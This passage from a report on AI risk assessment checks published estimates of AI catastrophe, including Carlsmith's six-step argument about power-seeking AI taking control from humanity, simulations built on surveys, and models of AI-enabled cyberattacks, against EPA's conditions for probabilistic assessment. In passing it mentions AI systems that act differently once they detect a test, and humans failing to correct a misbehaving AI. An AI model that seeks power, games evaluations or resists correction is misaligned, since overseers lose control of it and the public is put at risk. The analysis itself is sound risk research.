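How organisers ask a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Experts and superforecasters are probably harder to influence, but that needs testing. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect on experts and superforecasters could still be large.

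Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% probability.

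Experts were therefore better at anticipating AI progress, though it surprised them too. That difference explains only part of the disagreement about extinction. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. Such tournaments should improve estimates of how fast AI will advance. On the evidence so far,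 they wouldn't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe, and so neither would performance weights like Cooke's.

The method of combining answers can also change the overall estimate. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%. The median is 0.1%, the geometric mean is 0.17% and the ordinary mean is 2.1%. The Delphi study reports means and the tournament reports medians, so their results would be hard to compare even if they used the same endpoints. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros given by some participants, mostly superforecasters.

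### Which inputs could rest on evidence?

An analyst can check almost nothing about a single overall probability of AI catastrophe. Splitting the risk into stages at least shows which parts could be based on evidence.

| Input | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an AI system can perform a step in an attack | Capability tests | Tests are simpler than real conditions, and a system may behave differently when it detects one |
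| How much AI helps an attacker | Trials that compare people with and without AI | Volunteers differ from real attackers |
| How often attacks happen and what they cost | Incident reports | Many records don't mention whether AI played a part |
| How often safeguards fail | Testers' attempts to get past them | Attackers adapt |
| Whether people could regain control of a very capable AI system that resisted them | Simulations | No precedent |

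Capability tests are the most plentiful evidence, but they cover only the beginning of the chain. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than measures of it, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and how well the targets defend themselves. Experts must still use their judgment to estimate the probability of a successful attack from a test score. Baseline data may also become scarcer, because fewer attacks happen without AI as attackers adopt it. That would make it harder to tell how much difference AI makes.

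Attack success rates look more like EPA's kind of data, because testers can repeat an attempt many times. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, they would see no successes 97% of the time, and someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may succeed more often than their earlier ones.

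Such data may be most useful for checking parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with the results of controlled trials, such as trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. This would test one input, much as new soil samples do at a Superfund site. This kind of check works much better for cyberattacks than for loss of control over AI, where several stages have no precedent.

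Experts must fill the gaps, and people who know both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce. Some modellers have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues report some promising agreement between the models' answers and those of human experts, though agreement doesn't show that either is right. They also point out that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular.

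### The argument over numbers without data

Supporters of quantitative modelling argue that decisions already depend on judgments about risk, so people should state those judgments openly. A company that releases an AI system has in effect judged the risk acceptable, even if nobody there wrote down a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people estimating AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The essay argues that when doing nothing is also a choice, there is no alternative to rough expert estimates.

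Touzet and colleagues add practical reasons for using numbers. Officials can use them to compare scenarios, weigh risks against benefits, and find the step at which AI adds most to the danger, where a safeguard would help most. Analysts can also revise them. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, and that a certain warning sign would appear in 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. If the sign appears, the probability should rise to 25%. Someone who had said only that the danger was "fairly low" would have no clear way to make that revision. But the 60% and the 20% are judgments too, and if nobody has ever seen a dangerous system, the 60% isn't based on data.

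Critics reply that such numbers look more precise than they are. Some participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that detailed models were worthwhile when the evidence is so thin, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may create "a false sense of accuracy". Touzet and colleagues caution that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. The tournament gives little reason to think that AI catastrophe passes Morgan's test of whether a subject has experts who can make useful predictions.

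Validation is the hardest requirement to meet. Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophe, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the estimate. An analyst can still test whether a model is consistent and whether small changes in the inputs overturn the result, but a model that passes both tests can be wrong.

The critics' position also has a drawback, because rejecting the numbers may simply return the decision to unstated judgment. A Superfund manager who sets a simulation aside can fall back on EPA's cautious defaults, but no agency has agreed on any for AI catastrophe. One alternative is to require particular safeguards whatever the estimated probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine such firm requirements with probabilistic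 estimates. They want the same for AI, but say that developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about systems whose workings they don't fully understand.

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on its use. Two models may produce very different estimates of expected damage but the same ranking of safeguards by how much damage they would prevent, and that ranking can be enough to set priorities. Deciding whether the total risk is acceptable is much harder, because the analyst must get the magnitude right and include every important scenario. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give only a lower bound, since they cover a fraction of the ways AI could cause harm.

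Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Their figures arguably don't support this comparison, which requires roughly accurate probabilities of a clearly defined harm. Their own caveats about calibration and the endpoint give reasons to doubt that the figures meet either requirement.

### When the model itself may be wrong

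Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raise a different problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When experts calculate a very small risk, the chance that their argument contains a mistake may be far larger than the risk itself. The full probability has two parts:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the total risk. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, so the estimate hardly affects the total.

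Ord and his co-authors accept that their own argument might be flawed too, but reply that its effect would be large even if the chance of a flaw were 90%. In the example, the remaining 10% chance that they are right would still put the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and argues that the chance of a flawed safety assessment mostly determines the ceiling on the risk. The actual risk can be far below that ceiling, because most statistical errors don't reverse a paper's conclusion, and a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the accelerator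 dangerous. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is another judgment made without data.

For AI, the effect of model error depends on the size of the estimate. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. The full probability is then between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on the risk if the model is wrong. If the chance of a bad error is 50%, which may be more realistic for a model that nobody can validate, the range is 2.5% to 52.5%. Allowing for model error can therefore raise or lower a moderate estimate, but it can lower a tiny one only very slightly.

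This objection therefore applies most strongly to the lowest forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that figure was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 1 in 1,000, the total probability would be about 11 in a million.

A superforecaster could reply that 1 in a million was an overall judgment that already allowed for mistakes. If so, adding model error would count it twice, which is the kind of mistake Condition 8 is meant to prevent. The calculation applies to the output of a particular model, while an elicited probability may or may not already include the chance that the model is wrong. An analyst can find out by asking experts for the probability of catastrophe if the model is right, the chance that the model is badly wrong, and the probability of catastrophe in that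 case.

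## How do published AI catastrophe models measure up?

This section assesses each model's published text against EPA's eight conditions and Principle 6, under which analysts should be explicit about expert judgment. The assessments are this report's, not EPA's, and the people who built the models were not writing for EPA. AI has no agreed standard to use instead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it means.

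### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes, in six steps, one way AI systems could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

| Step | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
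| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most jobs |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | Training and testing may remove the problem |
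| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act earlier |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain it |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

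EPA's policy covers only assessments with at least one input distribution, so it doesn't cover these single numbers. Its conditions are still a useful check. For Condition 1 (problem formulation), Carlsmith gives a date, a type of harm and a dollar threshold for step 4. But he says he hasn't worded the steps precisely enough for a real forecast, and two people who disagree about a step may be interpreting it differently.

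Anyone can reproduce the 5% by hand, which satisfies much of Condition 2. But in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps. Raising step 3 alone from 40% to 78% would bring the product to 10%, and raising steps 3 and 5 to 56% each would do the same. A reader can't tell whether he had come to think that safe systems were harder to build, that unsafe ones were harder to contain, or something else.

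Carlsmith also reports a sensitivity test (Condition 3), in which low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. He doesn't publish those inputs or say which step affected the result most. An appendix condenses the argument to three steps of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He chose these numbers to be consistent with the original six probabilities, so the appendix isn't an independent check on the first model.

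Condition 8 is meant to prevent double counting. At step 3, Carlsmith lowers the probability partly because regulation, liability and public backlash would discourage companies from using doubtful systems. At step 4, he lowers it again, partly because market pressure and regulation would discourage large failures. Both reductions could be right if the second covers only what remains after the first, but he doesn't separate the two effects.

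He does best on Principle 6. He calls every number subjective, gives reasons for each, and says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. Publishing the low and high inputs, and the step-by-step changes behind the 2022 revision, would take little work and fix most of the other shortfalls.

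### Rerunning the argument with distributions

Carlsmith hasn't published his own ranges, so a rerun has to assume some. It could treat each of the first five probabilities as equally likely to be anywhere within 20 percentage points of his figure, and the sixth anywhere within 5 points. Step 3, for example, would run from 20% to 60%. The average of each range would still be his figure.

In the table, "independent" means that an error at one step gives no information about errors at the others. "Fully linked" means that all six probabilities are at the same point in their ranges, so if one is at its maximum, they all are.

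| Probability of catastrophe by 2070 | Independent | Fully linked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Median | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 1.8% to 10% | 0.6% to 23% |
| Chance that it is above 10% | 6% | 31% |

If the errors are independent, the mean stays at Carlsmith's figure. Fully linking them raises the mean by 50%, the most these ranges allow, and affects the upper tail much more. A manager who wanted to be 95% sure that the probability was no more than about 10% could be if the errors were independent, but not if they were fully linked.

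If the errors are independent, steps 3 and 5 account for about two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the result, because a 20-point change is half of a 40% estimate but less than a third of a 65% estimate. Different ranges would change which steps contribute most, so the missing inputs to Carlsmith's own test matter.

### What the reviewers' numbers add

Full linkage is an extreme assumption, but there is some evidence that people's errors at different steps are linked. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and 12 sets of answers are public. The overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The median is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%.

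Nine of the 12 reviewers gave a number for all six steps. There are two ways to average them:

- Averaging the nine answers at each step, and then multiplying the six averages, gives 5.6%.
- Multiplying each reviewer's six answers, and then averaging the nine products, gives 11.2%.

The second figure is twice the first because reviewers who were worried at one step tended to be worried at others. The nine reviewers are a small and unrepresentative group, but the effect is larger than in the rerun because they disagreed by far more than 20 points. Thorstad put step 3 at 0.1%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 75%.

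Some reviewers objected to the six steps themselves. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the steps multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%, partly because he suspected that a long chain of steps biases the estimate downwards. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Soares replaced most of the chain with two broader steps and gave each a probability of 95%.

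Soares also thought that survival, not catastrophe, should be the outcome that needs several things to go right. If a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, its estimated probability can be many times higher, as in the earlier example of a plant with two safeguards. Adjusting the ranges of Carlsmith's inputs would not reveal this.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Multiplying these medians gives 0.2%, but the median of the superforecasters' overall estimates was 1%, so the method of combining their answers changed the result by a factor of five.

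Their answers to a differently worded question also show why Condition 1 matters. The group gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply a chance of at least 2.4%, more than twice the earlier 1%. The later date or the change of wording may explain the difference.

### A simulation with survey answers

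In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI risk. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if human-level AI arrived. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* by Bates, kept the structure of Carlsmith's model but replaced his single numbers with the spread of answers to a survey. Bates, who also posted the essay as Froolow, works in health economics, where analysts routinely run Monte Carlo simulations.

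The survey had 42 respondents from the community interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The simulation built thousands of "synthetic" forecasts, each made by taking one survey answer for every step and multiplying the answers together. The forecasts estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity, with no deadline.

More than half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, including about a third that were below 1%. About 8% were above 35%. The mean was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. The median was between the two, under 3%. To calculate the geometric mean of the odds, an analyst converts each probability into odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back into a probability.

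Bates argued that the low figures describe the situation better, because a chain of uncertain steps produces many low-risk results and a few very high ones. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that finding out whether we do is more useful than refining the average.

Critics accepted that the spread matters but objected to the headline figure. Suppose you think the probability of some event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and the ordinary mean gives 25%. A bet that pays you $80 if the event happens and costs you $20 if it doesn't is worth $5 to you on average, but if you used 9% you would expect to lose $11 and refuse it.

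Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, and some of the critics agreed. The dispute is therefore about what the spread represents. Pooling rules apply if it represents disagreement among 42 people, but a decision about costs and benefits needs the ordinary mean if it represents one person's uncertainty about the world. The simulation starts with disagreement among people and ends with a claim about one person's uncertainty, but 42 confident people who disagreed with each other could produce the same spread as 42 people who were each unsure.

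The essay meets the conditions fairly well. Bates published the spreadsheet and the survey questions, so a reader can rerun the simulation and check whether its percentiles are stable. The essay also compares the simulation with simpler estimates, as Condition 7 requires, and identifies an influential step, which is whether people could correct a misbehaving AI. Non-experts thought the odds were roughly even, while experts thought people would fail three times in four. This difference explains almost all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates.

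The inputs are weaker. Bates reports that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and that some held two-peaked beliefs that they could not enter in the survey. The analysis also changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, because certainty has no finite odds. As a result, someone who answered 99.9% counts as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

Dependence between a person's answers is a larger problem, because a synthetic forecast can combine a worried person's answer at one step with a relaxed person's answer at the next. Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers, mixing answers this way would halve the mean. An easy fix is to keep each respondent's answers together, rerun the simulation and report both results.

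Bates acknowledged that the results hold only under specific structural assumptions, and tested one of them in a follow-up essay. Allowing either a catastrophe or a solution to the alignment problem to come first lowered the estimated risk by about a third. Critics expected other structural changes to raise it.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed recent attempt comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, and its collaborators. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates a yearly financial loss:

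**Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four inputs by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $253 million.

The modellers first use police, industry and government figures to estimate the inputs for a world without useful AI. They divide the probability of a successful attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Then they ask how each input would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They measure ability by the hardest task the system can solve on either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws.

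Human experts answered these questions for only one of the nine models, the one of ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each input and level of ability, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed and revised their answers. This model alone required about 50 such estimates from each expert.

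For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions, calculates the loss and repeats. This preserves the links between inputs that come from each expert's optimism or pessimism, and Bates's simulation needs the same correction. The model is also a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each attack step depends on the previous step and the AI system's ability.

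### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. Losses rose further for a hypothetical system able to solve every task in the benchmarks. None of the four inputs was the main cause in every model.

In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the loss. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, and they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The second reason is an artefact of the method. For quantities such as damage, the team fits a curve whose mean is:

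**Mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6**

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $4 million, the mean falls to about $2.6 million. The model then shows AI reducing mean damage by 35%, even though the expert's estimate was that AI makes the typical attack worse.

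In the ransomware model, the probabilities given by human experts and by the language model differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These differences compound when the ransomware model multiplies its inputs, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated results may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine models.

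The human experts' answers had problems too. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The mean of the experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a minority of high draws largely determined the headline increase.

### Where the cyber models pass and fail

These models come closest to EPA's idea of a documented assessment. Their endpoint is clear, though it is a yearly loss of any size, not a catastrophe. The sensitivity analysis uses one method that varies with the whole distribution and another that divides the total change among the inputs. The models are also designed to avoid double counting. For example, they don't include an attacker's skill at avoiding detection as a separate step if it already affects the success of other steps.

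The methods paper describes a small experiment to test the expert review of the baseline. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities with reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is weak evidence, but EPA's policy doesn't require any test of reviewers.

The models only partly account for dependence between variables. They leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. They also condition each step only on the one before it, which is safe only if success at the previous step implies success at all the earlier ones. That won't always be true, because Murray and colleagues say the order of steps in the calculation need not match the order in a real attack.

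To save time, the team didn't ask how AI would change any probability that was already 85% or higher. A single probability of 85% can rise by at most 18% in relative terms, but if a model had five such steps, raising them all to 100% would more than double the chance of a successful attack.

Other omissions push the results in different directions. The models raise the estimate by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't adapt. They lower it by excluding entirely new kinds of attack and by using the experts' ranges, which describe uncertainty about average damage, not the size of a rare, enormous loss. The published results aren't enough to determine the net effect.

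The use of averages also limits what the results can support. The abstract of the methods paper offers claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but the simulation gives a distribution for the *expected* yearly loss, and actual losses would vary around it from year to year. The distribution could be narrow and centered on $1 billion even if most years cost almost nothing and one year in 50 cost $50 billion. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe means estimating the chance of that $50 billion year, which would take a separate model of extreme losses, as Murray and colleagues recommend.

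Some gaps are only in the documentation. The main text of the cyber report doesn't include the number of draws, a repeat of the simulation with different random numbers, or a comparison with a point estimate. It gives one full baseline model as an example and says the code, prompts and experts' reasons will be provided separately.

On Principle 6, Murray and colleagues are open about their use of judgment and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. However, the language model may not count as an expert under EPA's definition. The definition allows the study team to recognise it as one, but also requires experience, which an invented career does not provide. The most convincing fix would be to have human experts estimate a second scenario and check whether the language model's estimates are too low there as well.

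### A capability model with public code

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model of when AI will reach certain abilities. The model doesn't estimate harm, so it could supply only the first of Carlsmith's steps and has no column in the table below. But the dispute over its 2025 version, which the group built for its AI 2027 scenario, illustrates what Condition 3 can miss.

One version of the forecast assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is:

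**6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months**

AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length within five years, whether it starts from tasks that take a minute or a day. Critics objected that assumptions like this largely determined the forecast, whatever ranges the modellers gave the other inputs. The modellers replied that it isn't absurd for the curve to reach unlimited task length, because that fairly describes an AI system that matches people at everything. They have since rebuilt the model around how much AI speeds up AI research.

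This argument was possible because the code was public, so outsiders could run the model with other starting points. The argument is harder to settle, because past data may fit both a steady doubling time and a slowly shrinking one.

### The models against the conditions

| Requirement | Carlsmith | Bates | Cyber models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Problem formulation | Partly: has a date, but loose wording | Partly: no date, ambiguous terms | Yes, for yearly losses |
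| 2. Reproducible methods | Yes for 5%, no for the later 10% | Yes: public spreadsheet | Partly: one full example, code promised |
| 3. Sensitivity results | Partly: a range without its inputs | Yes for inputs, one structural test later | Yes for inputs, no for structure |
| 4. Dependence | Partly: discussed, not measured | Partly: mixes different people's answers | Partly: keeps each expert's answers together, omits other links |
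| 5. Distributions | None published | Partly: survey spread, flawed questions | Partly: fitted curves explained, full inputs for one example |
| 6. Numerical stability | Not applicable | Readers can test it | Not shown |
| 7. Point estimate | Yes: it is one | Yes | Not shown |
| 8. Nothing counted twice | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Principle 6. Explicit judgment | Yes | Partly: treats disagreement as uncertainty about the world | Yes, but simulated experts are doubtful |

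Every model falls short in how it handles dependence between events. Touzet and colleagues likewise found that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook it. The gap is partly due to missing data, since nobody has observed the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. But analysts can still follow Principle 14 by trying several assumed links, which requires no data, and the rerun above took only a few lines of arithmetic.

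The models also do little to test alternative structures, and the main obstacle is effort. Soares's objection suggests an obvious second equation for Carlsmith's argument, and the cyber models could include a small allowance for unlisted routes of attack. Murray and colleagues describe such an allowance but set it to zero for simplicity.

Most of the remaining failures come from missing documentation: unpublished ranges, an unexplained revision, and an unstated number of draws. The models' authors could fix these in days. The cyber models also lack data that exist but aren't public, because victims hide attacks to protect their reputations and security companies keep their records private.

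Better documentation would not show whether any of the estimates is right. The cyber models make predictions that someone could check soon. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise so much that security companies would notice. If that rise doesn't follow, the model is probably wrong. Carlsmith's estimate has no comparable test before 2070, although some of his early steps could prove true or false much sooner.
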